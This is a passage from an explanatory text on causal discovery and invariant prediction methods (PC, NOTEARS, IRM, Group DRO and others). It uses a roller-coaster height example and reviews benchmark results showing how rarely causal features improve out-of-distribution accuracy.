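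FCI is more cautious than PC, but *Conditional Independence Tests for Constraint-Based Causal Discovery* (2026) describes it as needing much more computation because it runs additional tests. Like PC, it still relies on faithfulness and correct test results. Researchers can add what they already know by requiring or forbidding particular marks.

### Which of two variables is the cause?

With only two columns, such as age and height, there is no third variable to condition on, so the PC algorithm can't find the direction. But the noise may be unrelated to the input when we predict in one direction and related to it in the other. In the example, heights vary equally widely around the average at every age. When we predict age from height, however, the spread depends on the height. Ages have a standard deviation of about 1.0 years among children of 122 cm, but only 0.45 years among children of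 98 cm, because four out of five of the latter are four years old and the park has no younger visitors.

Mooij, Peters and colleagues (2014), in *Distinguishing cause from effect using observational data*, review methods that use this asymmetry. An additive noise model has the form

Y = f(X) + noise,

where the noise is independent of X. If such a model fits from X to Y but not from Y to X, the method concludes that X is the cause. It first estimates a curve that predicts Y from X, and another that predicts X from Y. It then measures how strongly the errors of each prediction depend on the input, and chooses the direction in which the dependence is weaker.

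The method can't work if f is a straight line and both X and the noise follow bell curves. Predicting age from height would then leave errors independent of height, so both directions would fit perfectly. A curved f usually breaks the symmetry, and so does a straight line if X or the noise doesn't follow a bell curve. LiNGAM (linear non-Gaussian acyclic model) uses the second case and extends it to many variables. In the roller coaster example, the asymmetry arises because all ages from four to ten are equally common. If the visitors' ages followed a bell curve, the asymmetry would disappear, even though children would grow in the same way.

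Real heights don't quite fit an additive noise model in either direction. In the American growth charts, heights vary more at older ages. But as a share of the median height, the standard deviation rises only from 4% at age four to 5% at ten, so the model would fit the logarithm of height better. Mooij and colleagues describe a broader class of models that allows for such transformations.

They also collected 100 pairs of real variables whose causal direction they thought was clear, including age and height. The data for that pair come from 452 patient records in a dataset on irregular heartbeats, minus two patients with recorded heights of 680 and 780 cm. They justify the direction as they did for the ride, by treating a wait of a few years as an intervention on age. Another age–height pair comes from 4,177 sea snails, with "age" measured as the number of rings in the shell plus 1.5. They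 admit that surgically changing a snail's size might change the number of rings, so they had to assume that the snails had grown naturally, which makes the rings a good proxy for age.

On the 95 pairs in which both variables are single numbers, the original additive noise method chose the right direction 63% of the time, give or take 10 percentage points, compared with 50% for guessing. Ranking its decisions by confidence gave a score of 0.74, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. A variant was right 69% of the time but had a lower ranking score. Neither difference was statistically significant.

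These results are encouraging, but they could be due to chance. Many of the pairs come from the same dataset, so the researchers gave them less weight, and the 95 pairs count as only 37. The researchers also compared 37 versions of the methods. They estimated that, after correcting for that many comparisons, they would need about 120 independent pairs for an accuracy of 65% to be significant. Another family of methods had reached about 80% on an earlier, smaller collection, but did much worse on this one. One of its better versions compares only each variable's standard deviation with its range. This version works on the real pairs for reasons nobody fully understands, but does no better than chance on simulated ones.

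### Scoring whole graphs

An algorithm can also score each possible graph and look for the best, instead of testing one independence at a time. The score rewards a graph for fitting the data and penalises it for each extra arrow. Once height is in the graph, an arrow from age to admission would hardly improve the fit, so the penalty would rule it out. Markov equivalent graphs get the same score under the usual scoring rules, so the three graphs for the ride would tie for first place.

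The number of possible graphs is a serious obstacle. Three variables allow 25 graphs without loops, five allow 29,281, and ten allow about 4 × 10¹⁸. Finding the best one is NP-hard, so no known method is fast in every case. Greedy Equivalence Search, a standard method, therefore adds arrows one at a time while the score improves, then removes them one at a time. It moves between sets of equivalent graphs instead of single graphs.

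In 2018, a method called NOTEARS turned the search into a problem that gradient descent or similar methods can solve. It represents the graph as a table of numbers, W, in which the entry in row i and column j is the effect of variable i on variable j. An entry of zero means there is no arrow. The method then looks for the W that minimises

average squared error of predicting every variable from its direct causes,

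subject to the condition

trace(exp(W∘W)) − d = 0.

Here d is the number of variables, and W∘W is W with every entry squared. If we multiply k copies of this table together, a number on the diagonal of the result is above zero only if a path of k arrows leads from a variable back to itself. The exponential adds up the results for all path lengths, so the condition holds exactly when the graph has no loops. Since the expression changes smoothly with W, the computer can adjust all the arrows at once instead of trying one graph after another.

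NOTEARS recovered simulated graphs remarkably well. *Beware of the Simulated DAG!* (Reisach, Seiler and Weichwald, 2021) explains why, and the explanation is easy to check with age and height. If the arrow points from age to height, the total squared error is the variance of age plus the part of the variance of height that age can't predict. If the arrow points the other way, it is the variance of height plus the part of the variance of age that height can't predict. The table shows both totals for the visitors in the example.

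| Units | age → height | height → age |
|---|---|---|
| years and centimetres | 40 | 180.8 |
| years and metres | 4.004 | 0.818 |
| both scaled to a variance of 1 | 1.2 | 1.2 |

The method correctly gives an arrow from age to height when heights are in centimetres, but reverses it when the same heights are in metres. This happens because the squared error is lower when the arrow runs from the variable with the smaller variance to the one with the larger variance, and the units determine which variance is larger.

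In simulations, when one variable causes another, the cause usually has the smaller variance. Each variable inherits variation from its causes and adds its own noise, so variances tend to increase from cause to effect. Reisach and colleagues measured this by the share of directed paths that lead from a lower to a higher variance. In simulated linear models with commonly used settings, this share averaged above 94%.

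They then wrote a deliberately simple program that sorts the variables by variance and predicts each one from those before it. It matched the best continuous methods on the simulated tests. When they rescaled every variable to the same variance, NOTEARS and a related method no longer found the true graph, or even the right set of equivalent graphs. On the real datasets they examined, neither method was consistently better, with or without rescaling. Even after rescaling, the way the simulations are generated leaves a pattern in the correlations that a program could use instead of variance.

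The variances worked as a shortcut, as position did for the network that distinguished stars from moons. The usual tests didn't reveal this because the test graphs came from the same kind of simulation as the graphs used to develop the methods.

### Models trained to discover graphs

Recent systems learn from examples how to do causal discovery. Rojas-Carulla and colleagues describe an earlier classifier that learned from many labelled pairs to recognise the causal direction between two variables. *DAG-FM* (2026) describes the newer approach, which predicts whole graphs. A program creates a large number of causal graphs, chooses random mechanisms for each and generates data from them. A neural network learns to predict each graph from its data. The trained network can then predict a graph for a new dataset without further training.

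Such models can include features that older methods lack. *Arrow* (2026) presents a model whose output is guaranteed to have no loops, and the model in *FoundCause* (2026) also predicts where hidden confounders are. These models can also be fast. In *CausalArena*, Li, Liu and colleagues (2026) compared 18 methods and found that Arrow, once loaded, took under a tenth of a second per graph on average, compared with about 20 seconds for PC and 30 for NOTEARS.

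Li and colleagues built 1,200 simulated systems to compare the methods. Most have randomly generated graphs and mechanisms, 100 represent practical situations such as a household during a wildfire, and 100 contain scientific formulas. The table gives the average F1 score of some of the methods on 1,000 records from each system. F1 combines the share of reported arrows that are right with the share of true arrows found, and a perfect graph scores 1. The control puts the variables in a random order and predicts each from those before it. GIES is a version of Greedy Equivalence Search that can also use data from experiments. The last three methods are pretrained models.

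| Method | Random systems | Practical situations | Scientific formulas |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random-order control | 0.28 | 0.25 | 0.20 |
| PC | 0.31 | 0.33 | 0.22 |
| LiNGAM | 0.21 | 0.20 | 0.24 |
| NOTEARS | 0.28 | 0.20 | 0.18 |
| GIES | 0.48 | 0.55 | 0.47 |
| CDFM | 0.42 | 0.43 | 0.41 |
| TabCausal | 0.50 | 0.42 | 0.47 |
| FoundCause | 0.62 | 0.63 | 0.52 |

NOTEARS is no better than the control by this measure, although it produces far fewer wrong arrows. PC may score low partly because it leaves the direction of some links open, while the benchmark scores complete arrows. Methods did relatively well where their assumptions held. For instance, LiNGAM had its largest advantage on linear mechanisms.

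FoundCause leads in all three columns, but on 13 real datasets with published graphs it averaged only 0.21, compared with 0.39 for CDFM and 0.34 for TabCausal. More data of the same kind is unlikely to close such gaps. In a test with 30 variables, most methods that improved did so between 100 and 1,000 records, and scores levelled off after about 2,000. Arrow and another pretrained model did worse with 10,000 records than with 1,000.

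A pretrained model may have been trained on systems much like those in the test, and a published benchmark can be used to train later models. Li and colleagues have therefore released only half of their systems so far. They also compared each model's results on the kinds of system covered by its documented training data with its results on other kinds. The models' lead was only modestly smaller on the other kinds, so such overlap doesn't seem to explain most of their success in simulations. The models may still rely on regularities that all the simulations share but real data lack.

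The low scores on real data are also hard to interpret, because the published graphs may be wrong. Experts drew some of them and others are based on experiments, but nobody has independently confirmed that each is the only correct graph.

### What experiments add

An experiment can distinguish between graphs that are Markov equivalent, and in the roller coaster example one experiment on height is enough. Suppose the park again hands out insoles of random thickness. If the true graph is age → height → admission, children with thick insoles will get in more often, but they won't be any older than the others. If the arrows all ran the other way, the insoles would change the children's ages but not their admissions. If height caused both age and admission, the insoles would change both.

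In a large system, however, one experiment shows the effects of only the variables it changes. To test how much a limited number of experiments helps, Li and colleagues replaced 200 of the 1,000 records with experimental ones. On the systems with scientific formulas, this raised the F1 score from 0.47 to 0.52 for GIES and from 0.47 to 0.53 for TabCausal, but neither score rose on the random systems. The score of another method, IGSP, fell from 0.21 to 0.16 on the systems with formulas. In a separate test, it fell from 0.40 to 0.13 when each experimental record involved changes to several variables at once. IGSP compares data from different experiments using independence tests, which need enough records from each experiment.

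Seven of the real datasets include experiments. One is a well-known set of measurements of signalling proteins in cells. Two come from the Causal Chambers, a wind tunnel and a light tunnel in which researchers can set some of the variables and measure the rest. The other four record the traffic of a system called PetShop. TabCausal had the highest average F1 score across the seven, but that score was only 0.46, which means that many arrows were missing or wrong even with experimental data. TabCausal and three other methods did better with the experimental records than without them, while GIES and IGSP hardly changed and one method got worse.

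Changes that nobody planned as experiments can sometimes help identify causes. Children at the second park are shorter for their age, but those of a given height get in just as often as at the first. A researcher with records from both parks could use this consistency to identify height as the direct cause without working out the rest of the graph. A method called invariant causal prediction is based on this idea.

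## Can a model be trained to favour causal features without knowing the graph?

Invariant causal prediction searches for the direct causes of a target, assuming that the mechanism producing the target is the same in every environment. *Causal inference using invariant prediction* (Peters, Bühlmann and Meinshausen, 2015) proposes testing every possible set of features and rejecting any set whose relation to the target differs between environments. The full set of direct causes should pass, so a feature that appears in every passing set must be a direct cause.

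Records of age and height from both parks give us four sets to test. The table covers two situations. In one, children at the second park are 6 cm shorter at every age. In the other, the second park differs only in its mix of ages.

| Features in the set | Shorter children at the second park | Different mix of ages only |
|---|---|---|
| none | fails: 54.8% get in at one park, 40.5% at the other | fails |
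| age | fails: at age seven, 63% against 25% | passes |
| height | passes | passes |
| age and height | passes | passes |
| In every passing set | height | nothing |

In the first situation, the method correctly identifies height. In the second, age predicts admission equally well at both parks, so {age} passes too and no feature appears in every passing set. The method then returns an empty set, which isn't wrong but isn't useful. It needs environments in which the proxy's relation to the target changes. With records from only one park, even the empty set passes, because there is no other park to compare.

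Peters and colleagues prove that if each test rejects a correct set at most 5% of the time, then with a probability of at least 95% every feature the method names is a direct cause. The method names only features that appear in every passing set, so whenever the full set of direct causes passes, every named feature belongs to it. The guarantee depends only on the test of that one set, and therefore holds however many other sets the researcher tests.

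One of their tests fits a single regression to the data from all environments and checks whether its errors have the same mean and spread in each. With equal numbers of records from the two parks, predictions from age alone would average about 7 percentage points too low at the first park and 7 too high at the second.

Unlike the PC algorithm, the method doesn't assume faithfulness. In the previous section, PC drew a wrong arrow for a park whose height limit rises by 6 cm for each year of age, because half of each age group got in. Suppose a second park uses the same rule, but its children are 6 cm shorter at every age. Only about 16% of each age group would get in, so the empty set and {age} would fail. {Height} would fail too, because children of a given height are older at the second park and face a higher limit. Only {age, height} would pass, and both are direct causes under that rule.

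The researcher doesn't need to know what differs between the environments. Peters and colleagues illustrate this with data from gene-knockout experiments. The activity of the gene YMR321C varies more in the experiments than in ordinary observations, so the empty set fails. The difference is no longer significant after accounting for the activity of another gene, YPL273W. The method then returns YPL273W if every set that passes includes it, and nothing otherwise.

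Even a single park's data can be split into environments, as long as the variable used for the split isn't an effect of the target. Splitting the records by year would be safe, but if the attendant makes mistakes, splitting them by who owns a ride photo would make {height} fail, because everyone with a photo got in, including the 118 cm child whom the attendant misread.

The assumptions can also fail in ways that splitting the data differently won't fix. If the second park raises its limit to 130 cm, the method will reject every set of features, given enough records. The same happens if the columns contain the inaccurate camera's readings instead of true heights, because a reading of 120 cm is weaker evidence of being tall enough where children are shorter. In either case, the researcher learns that something is wrong but not what it is. The method also becomes slow as columns are added,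 because it tests every subset of the features, and ten features have 1,024 subsets while thirty have over a billion.

### Invariant risk minimisation

Testing sets of columns makes little sense for photographs, because no single pixel causes an admission. *Invariant Risk Minimization* (Arjovsky, Bottou and colleagues, 2019) keeps the idea of invariance but lets the model construct its own features. The paper points out that developers usually shuffle data from different sources together, which destroys information about which correlations are stable, so its method, IRM, keeps the environments separate.

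It divides the model into a representation, Φ, which turns the input into features, and a classifier, w, which turns the features into a prediction. The objective is to choose Φ and w to minimise

Σₑ Rₑ(w∘Φ),

provided that, in every training environment e, no other classifier would achieve a lower Rₑ with the same Φ. Here w∘Φ is the complete model, Rₑ is its average error in environment e, and the sum covers all the training environments. Without the condition, this would be ordinary training.

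If Φ outputs a child's age, the condition fails, because the best prediction for seven-year-olds differs between the parks and a single w can't produce both predictions. If Φ outputs height, the same cut-off is best at both parks.

The condition is hard to enforce in a neural network, because checking it means solving a separate training problem for every environment. Arjovsky and colleagues therefore replace it with a penalty, and minimise

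Σₑ [ Rₑ(Φ) + λ × (slope of Rₑ(w·Φ) at w = 1)² ].

Φ is now the whole model and outputs the prediction, while w is a number that multiplies this output. The slope measures how much the error in environment e would change if all the predictions were scaled slightly up or down. If the slope is zero in every environment, no slight rescaling would reduce the error in any of them. Squaring makes positive and negative slopes count alike. The number λ sets how much invariance matters compared with accuracy on the training data, and λ = 0 gives ordinary training.

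Arjovsky and colleagues tested this by training models to tell the handwritten digits 0–4 from 5–9. They switched the label of a random quarter of the pictures, so the digit matched the label only 75% of the time. They then coloured each picture red or green so that the colour matched the label for 80% of pictures in one training environment, 90% in the other and only 10% in the test environment. Because they chose the colour based on the label, colour was an effect feature, like the ride photo. During training, it predicted the label better than the digit did.

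| Model | Accuracy in training environments | Accuracy in test environment |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 87.4% | 17.1% |
| IRM | 70.8% | 66.9% |
| Ordinary training on grey pictures | 73.5% | 73.0% |
| Best possible without colour | 75% | 75% |

The network trained in the ordinary way relied mainly on colour and did far worse than guessing when the colours were reversed. Compared with that network, IRM's accuracy was about 17 percentage points lower in training and about 50 points higher in the test. Its predictions weren't completely invariant, especially the most confident ones. Arjovsky and colleagues suspect there were too few of these confident predictions to compare between environments.

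IRM's success depends on details of the set-up. *Robust Classification under Class-Dependent Domain Shift* (2020) used another version of the coloured digits, with two colours for each label. The researchers ran the original code and divided the data into environments in two ways. The first had four environments, and each label had only one colour within each. The second had two environments, and each label's two colours appeared in a ratio of 60 to 40 in one and 40 to 60 in the other. IRM did no better than ordinary training with either division, although a model trained on grey pictures worked perfectly.

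### What the penalty misses

The two versions of IRM can give different answers, because the original condition allows w to be any function of the features, whereas the penalty only covers multiplying the predictions by a number. Kamath, Tangella and colleagues (2021) illustrate the difference in *Does Invariant Risk Minimization Capture Invariance?* by reducing the coloured digits to two bits. The label is +1 or −1. One bit represents the digit and matches the label 90% of the time in every environment. The other represents colour and matches the label 80% of the time in one training environment, 75% in the other and 10% in the test environment.

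When the first bit is +1, each method predicts the following values. The loss is half the average squared difference between prediction and label.

| Method | Prediction if the colour bit agrees | Prediction if it disagrees | Training losses | Test loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 0.94 | 0.45 | 0.15 and 0.16 | 0.28 |
| Original IRM | 0.80 | 0.80 | 0.18 and 0.18 | 0.18 |
| IRM restricted to rescaling | 0.96 | 0.29 | 0.15 and 0.17 | 0.38 |

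The restricted version depends more on colour than ordinary training does. In both training environments, its predictions are slightly too strong when the bits agree and too weak when they disagree. Making all the predictions stronger would improve the second group and worsen the first by the same amount, so there is no penalty. Kamath and colleagues prove that this can happen even with infinitely many training environments.

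All three methods still predict the label that the digit bit indicates, so they are equally accurate. Only their confidence is wrong, which would matter to someone who used the predictions as probabilities. When the digit matches the label 75% of the time, as in the original experiment, the restricted version does find the right predictor.

The same cancellation occurs at the roller coaster. Suppose nobody recorded heights, admission counts as +1 and refusal as −1, and ordinary training fits a model to equal numbers of records from both parks. The model gives seven-year-olds a 44% chance of admission, which is too low for the first park and too high for the second. At the first park, making all the predictions stronger would improve those for older children and worsen those for younger ones. At the second park, it would do the opposite. The effects cancel almost exactly at each park, so the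 penalty is close to zero, even though the original condition would rule this model out.

Limited data cause a different problem. If the attendant makes mistakes, the records might show, purely by chance, that 95% of tall children got in at the first park and 94% at the second. If applied strictly, the condition would then reject height as well. Kamath and colleagues describe IRM as extremely fragile in this respect.

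### How many environments are enough?

Even the original version has a larger problem. *The Risks of Invariant Risk Minimization* (Rosenfeld, Ravikumar and Risteski, 2020) analyses data in which some hidden features always have the same relation to the label, while the relation of others changes between environments. If the model sees a linear mixture of the two kinds, IRM reliably finds the invariant features only when there are more training environments than changing features. With fewer environments, its best solution uses some of the changing features.

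A combination of unstable proxies can appear invariant when there are too few parks. Suppose the average difference between admitted and refused children is 1 unit for proxy A and 3 for proxy B at one park, and 3 for A and 1 for B at another. Neither proxy is stable, but their sum differs by 4 units at both parks. If the random variation is the same everywhere, the best rule based on the sum is also the same, so the sum appears invariant. A third park where both differences are 1 would show that it isn't, because the sum would differ by only 2 there. With ten proxies there are far more possible combinations, and ruling them all out would generally take eleven parks.

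Such a combination also lowers the training error, so the objective favours it over the genuinely invariant solution. Rosenfeld and colleagues prove that a model that uses only changing features can satisfy the condition and have a lower training error than the best invariant model.

The result is worse for images, which are not linear mixtures. Rosenfeld and colleagues construct a model that behaves like the best invariant model on nearly all the training data and like an ordinarily trained model everywhere else. Its penalty is tiny because these exceptions are rare in training. But in an environment sufficiently unlike the training ones, almost every case is an exception, so the model is wrong nearly every time if the correlations are reversed there.

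The theorem shows that the objective allows such a model, not that training will find it. In the coloured digits experiment, training on two environments produced a much better model. Arjovsky and colleagues suspect that in many problems only the causal features can match across environments, even when there are just two, though they couldn't prove this for nonlinear models. Rosenfeld and colleagues reply that collecting environments that cover the whole range of possible ones would avoid the failure, but that ordinary training would then do about as well.

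One proposed repair, from a 2020 paper by Krueger and colleagues, penalises differences in a model's average error between environments. Another version uses the square root of that penalty. Rosenfeld and colleagues extend their theorems to these and similar objectives, and find the same weaknesses. The age model fitted to both parks illustrates one of these weaknesses. Its predictions are too low at one park by as much as they are too high at the other, so its average squared error is almost identical at both, and penalising the difference would not rule it out either.

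Letting w be a more flexible function would catch the age model. Arjovsky and colleagues suggest this but leave open how to build a suitable penalty. Kamath and colleagues report that other researchers argue IRM can have an advantage only when the inputs from different environments overlap considerably.

### Weighting the worst-off group

A simpler approach is to train for the worst case among known groups. Group DRO, short for group distributionally robust optimisation, chooses the model f that minimises

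max_g R_g(f),

where R_g is the average error in group g. The groups can be environments, or they can be combinations of a label and a proxy. The second choice is useful when the developer already suspects a particular proxy.

Suppose a model is given the earlier photographs, in which children under seven wear yellow wristbands and everyone else wears blue. It can read the colour perfectly but estimates height only as accurately as the 6 cm camera. The table shows how often two simple rules would be right in each group.

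| Group | Share of children | "Admit if the wristband is blue" | "Admit if the estimate is at least 120 cm" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tall enough, blue | 50.5% | 100% | 91% |
| Too short, yellow | 38.5% | 100% | 90% |
| Tall enough, yellow | 4.3% | 0% | 69% |
| Too short, blue | 6.7% | 0% | 71% |
| Everyone | 100% | 88.9% | 88.7% |

A developer choosing between these rules by average accuracy would pick the wristband rule. Group DRO would pick the height estimate, because the wristband rule is always wrong in two of the groups. Group DRO doesn't require knowing the causal graph, but somebody has to suspect that the wristbands are misleading and record their colour for every training picture.

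If the groups are just environments, the protection is weaker. Arjovsky and colleagues prove that, under fairly general conditions, minimising the worst error amounts to minimising some weighted average of the errors in the training environments. They illustrate the consequence with a target Y that has a direct cause X₁ and an effect X₂:

Y = X₁ + noise, X₂ = Y + noise.

The noise in X₂ has a variance of 1. X₁ and the noise in Y both have a variance of 10 in one training environment and 20 in the other. Training to minimise the error in the worse environment gives X₂ a weight of about 0.95 and X₁ a weight of about 0.05, because X₂ predicts Y very well in both. If someone set X₂ to a million, the prediction would be off by almost a million, while a model that used only X₁ would not be affected.

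Weighting therefore gives a model that works for mixtures of the training environments, whereas invariance is supposed to help in environments outside that range. Invariant causal prediction doesn't suit this example either, because the noise in Y differs between the environments, so even {X₁} fails a test that requires the errors to have the same spread. IRM only requires the best prediction to be the same across environments.

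### Adding altered examples

A developer who knows the proxy can also break its link with the target through counterfactual data augmentation, which adds copies of training examples with the proxy changed. If every coloured digit appears once in red and once in green, both times with its original label, colour no longer contains information about the label.

The model trained on grey pictures shows roughly what to expect from this, since it couldn't use colour either. It did better than IRM on both versions of the coloured digits, which suggests that if the developer can identify the proxy, dealing with it directly is better than relying on an algorithm to find it.

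When we change a feature in a training example, keeping the label is correct only if the change wouldn't affect the target. If the records include exact heights, we can copy the record of a 123 cm six-year-old, change the age to nine and keep the label "admitted". If the records contain only ages, changing a refused six-year-old's age to nine and keeping "refused" would create a misleading example, because most nine-year-olds are tall enough.

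Inaccurate measurements fall somewhere between these cases. If the park has only the 6 cm camera's readings, replacing every child's age with a random one lowers accuracy by three percentage points, as does deleting age.

### Telling the model which features matter

One can ask for an altered example's label instead of inventing it. In *Supervising Feature Influence*, Sen, Mardziel and colleagues (2018) consider credit decisions based on age and income, which are so closely correlated that a model trained in the ordinary way can rely on either.

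A feature's influence can be measured by replacing its value with one drawn at random from the data and counting how often the prediction changes. In a park with equal numbers of four- and ten-year-olds, age has an influence of 50% in the age rule and zero in the height rule, even though the two rules almost always agree.

Sen and colleagues prove that this freedom exists whenever many of the altered cases fall where there are hardly any real data. They also prove that if two models disagree on at most a share ε₁ of the real cases and ε₂ of the altered ones, the feature's influence in the two models differs by at most ε₁ + ε₂. Labels for altered cases therefore limit what the model can rely on. In the park, the useful cases to label would be a 125 cm four-year-old and a 115 cm ten-year-old, and the attendant could label both immediately.

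In their method, an expert looks at each feature's influence and chooses one that seems too high or too low. The computer generates cases with random values for that feature, a person labels them, and the model trains again with the new cases included. Sen and colleagues tested this on data about incomes, arrests and loans. They trained a reference model on each full dataset to provide the labels, then trained a second model on the data with a whole region of cases removed, which created artificial correlations. The second model received 200 newly labelled cases in each of 20 rounds.

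The influences in the second model moved close to those in the reference model. This happened fastest when the procedure picked the feature with the largest discrepancy, but picking features at random also worked. Errors fell on the full dataset and didn't rise on the biased data. Adding the same number of ordinary cases from the biased data hardly changed the influences.

The reference model could easily label any case, however unrealistic, but Sen and colleagues acknowledge that a real labeller might have to run an experiment to find the answer. A bank, for example, can't easily tell whether a 19-year-old with the income of a senior surgeon would repay a loan. The procedure also reproduces the labeller's idea of what matters, so if the labeller is wrong about the cause, the model will be wrong in the same way.

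People could also explain in words what matters. In *When Can Models Learn From Explanations?*, Hase and Bansal (2021) gave a language model written explanations of earlier examples to help it classify a new one. A second model chose which explanations to include. The explanations raised accuracy from below 65% to above 95% on an artificial task designed for the purpose, but did not improve it on three existing datasets with explanations written by people.

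Hase and Bansal used the artificial task to identify six conditions for success, and they suggest that each real dataset violates at least one. For instance, an explanation has to be relevant to new cases, and the model that chooses explanations has to be able to find it. They also note that a language model may already have learned the information in the explanation. Their experiments used RoBERTa, a model from 2019, so the results are weak evidence of how well current models use explanations.

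### When height is hidden in a photograph

Most of these methods are easier to apply if height has its own column. If the park has only photographs, a model must first learn a variable for height from the pixels. Causal representation learning is the attempt to recover such hidden variables, and ideally the causal relations among them, from raw data.

An identifiability theorem states conditions under which the data determine the hidden variables, at least up to unimportant differences such as whether height is in centimetres or inches. One common condition, which Rosenfeld and colleagues assume, is that different hidden values never produce the same image. Ordinary photographs can violate it, because a 130 cm child further from the camera can look the same size as a 120 cm child closer to it. A measuring board in the picture would solve this particular problem.

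Even if only one combination of height and, say, shirt brightness can explain each image, the images may not be enough to identify these as the right variables. Suppose the two are independent, follow bell curves and have been scaled to the same spread. Their sum and difference are then also independent and follow bell curves. A computer could describe the images equally well with either pair, although nobody would call "height plus brightness" a cause of admission.

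Data from a second park can help if we assume that mechanisms change one at a time. Moving to the park with shorter children changes height but not brightness, whereas it changes both their sum and their difference. The assumption therefore favours height and brightness as the features. It would mislead us if the second park also had brighter lighting.

The number of environments is again a practical obstacle. Arjovsky and colleagues prove that invariance in the training environments extends to all environments if the hidden variables are mixed linearly and the environments are diverse enough. The theorem requires roughly

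d − r + d/r

environments, where d is the number of inputs and r is the number of independent features in the representation. For images of 1,000 pixels and a representation with ten features, that would be 1,090 environments. The later result by Rosenfeld and colleagues depends on the number of changing hidden features instead of the number of pixels, which is usually a smaller requirement. Neither guarantee covers real photographs, since pixels are not linear mixtures of height, clothing and lighting.

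Another approach is to train a representation that doesn't reveal which environment an example came from. One network learns features for the main task, a second is trained to predict the environment from those features, and the first is also trained to make that prediction fail. But children at the second park are shorter, so height is evidence of which park a child is visiting. A representation that hides the park completely would have to discard information about height, the direct cause. Arjovsky and colleagues make the same objection to methods that force features to have the same distribution everywhere. The relation between height and admission should stay the same across parks, even if the distribution of heights differs.

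*Age Predictors Through the Lens of Generalization, Bias Mitigation, and Interpretability* (Paul, Ferrari and colleagues, 2026) applies networks of this kind to biological data. Its model predicts a mouse's age from its gene activity while hiding attributes such as the tissue the sample came from. When applied to data from a published study of the drug Elamipretide in mouse muscle, the model distinguished the control and treatment groups in every case, while conventional models failed in at least one. This suggests that the representation is useful on new data, but it can't show that the network recovered the hidden causes of ageing, because nobody has a list of the true causes to check against.

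### Invariant features that are not causes

Paul and colleagues give a more basic reason not to interpret such features as causes. The best-known age predictor, Steve Horvath's epigenetic clock, estimates a person's age from methylation, a chemical modification of DNA. Training on many tissues may have favoured methylation sites whose relation to age is similar in all of them. But the clock's target is time since birth, which no change to someone's DNA can alter. Age plausibly affects methylation rather than the reverse, so these stable features are more likely to be consequences of ageing, or to share a cause with it.

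The roller coaster can produce the same pattern. Suppose both parks give every rider a free photo, and the attendants misread the board for one child in twenty. At both parks, height then predicts admission correctly for 95% of children, and having a photo predicts it correctly for 100%. IRM would select the photo, since it is invariant across the training environments and has the lower error. Invariant causal prediction selects only features that appear in every set that passes its test. {Height} and {photo} both pass, so it would select no features.

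Arjovsky and colleagues prove a close link between invariance and causes, but their proof concerns invariance across all the environments that valid interventions could create, including ones in which somebody hands out photos at random. Two parks with the same photo policy contain no such intervention. A third park that charged for photos would reveal the difference, because some children without a photo would have been on the ride. No environment could make methylation a cause of someone's date of birth, however many tissues or populations the epigenetic clock's data covered.

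Researchers often treat the age these clocks predict as a measure of "biological age", a hidden state of the body that can differ between people born on the same day and that a treatment might influence. Paul and colleagues warn that this changes the causal question but not the model, which was trained only to predict calendar age. They report little evidence so far that the methylation sites used in clocks directly drive ageing. A drug that lowers the predicted age may have slowed ageing, or it may only have changed the methylation marks used in the prediction, much as insoles change a child's measured height without making the child grow.

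## Do causal features generalise better on real data, and what gets in the way?

In the roller coaster example, we know that height is the direct cause of admission and that the attendant applies the same rule at both parks. Nobody can be that certain about a survey or hospital records, so researchers have to test whether causal features help there. The results so far are mostly discouraging.

### Sixteen prediction tasks

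Nastl and Hardt found that models with all features beat models with only causal features on 16 tasks, all using tables of data about people. The tasks include predicting income, unemployment, voting and several medical outcomes. For each task, the researchers trained models on some groups of people and also tested them on a group the models had not seen. For example, models learned to predict diabetes from the answers of white survey respondents and were then tested on respondents of other races.

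Nastl and Hardt sorted the features by consulting published research, government institutions and a medical practitioner. They called a feature causal only if it almost certainly influences the target and the reverse is hard to argue. A wider set, "arguably causal", adds features whose influence is plausible but uncertain, or may run both ways. The table shows how they sorted the 25 features for diabetes, except for two that belong to neither set and aren't effects of diabetes.

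| Group | Number | Examples | Reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| Causal | 4 | sex, education, former smoking, marital status | research links each to later diabetes or its diagnosis |
| Added as arguably causal | 13 | obesity, diet, alcohol, exercise, mental health | they affect the risk, but people with diabetes may change their habits, and insulin can cause weight gain |
| Effect features | 6 | high blood pressure, high cholesterol, heart disease, stroke, health insurance | diabetes raises the medical risks, and its costs encourage people to get insured |

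For each set of features, the researchers trained 12 types of model, or 23 if the training data came from several groups. These included boosted decision trees, neural networks designed for tabular data, and methods such as Group DRO and IRM. They tried 50 settings for each type and chose the best using data from the training groups. The main results required about 42,000 trained models, and checking them required another 468,000.

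The next table describes three of the tasks. Its accuracy ranges are approximate because the paper plots the accuracies without listing them. The lower end of each range is close to the accuracy of always predicting the more common answer, and the models that use all features are at the upper end.

| Task | Test group | Features: all / arguably causal / causal | Accuracy in training groups | Accuracy in test group |
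|---|---|---|---|---|
| Does an employed adult earn at least $56,000? | New England, after training on the rest of the US | 23 / 15 / 4 | 70% to just over 80% | 60–80% |
| Does a person have a diabetes diagnosis? | other races, after training on white respondents | 25 / 17 / 4 | 87.2–87.8% | 82.5–83.5% |
| Will an intensive-care patient die in hospital? | Medicare patients, after training on patients with other insurance | 7,491 / 1,445 / 5 | 90–96% | 87–89% |

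The income task is much stronger evidence than the diabetes task. The best and worst diabetes models differ by only about one percentage point in the test group. Nastl and Hardt also report balanced accuracy, which averages the accuracies for people with and without a diagnosis, so giving everyone the same answer scores 50%. The diabetes models reach only about 56%, so none of them can predict the disease well from these survey answers.

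On seven of the 16 tasks, models that used only causal features did little more than predict the more common answer for everyone. Such a model has learned too little to be useful, which also leaves little that could fail in a new group.

Causal features generally didn't reduce the drop in accuracy in the new group, so they lacked an advantage that might have made up for lower overall accuracy. On seven tasks, the drop was significantly smaller with all features. It was smaller with causal features only for hospital deaths, because the model using them predicted that practically every patient would survive.

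These losses are hard to interpret because the outcome may be more common in one group. On the diabetes task, always giving the same answer loses 4.7 percentage points, and the plotted models lose between about 4.2 and 5.0. Most of that loss therefore comes from the higher rate of diabetes in the test group, which no choice of features can change.

Five tasks had features that were probably effects of the target. Models using only these features did no better than a constant answer in the training groups, and on two tasks they did extremely badly in the test group. But adding the effect features to the causal ones improved accuracy in the test group on all five tasks. An effect can contain evidence about the target that the causes lack, just as a ride photo can show that the attendant misread the board.

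### Letting algorithms choose

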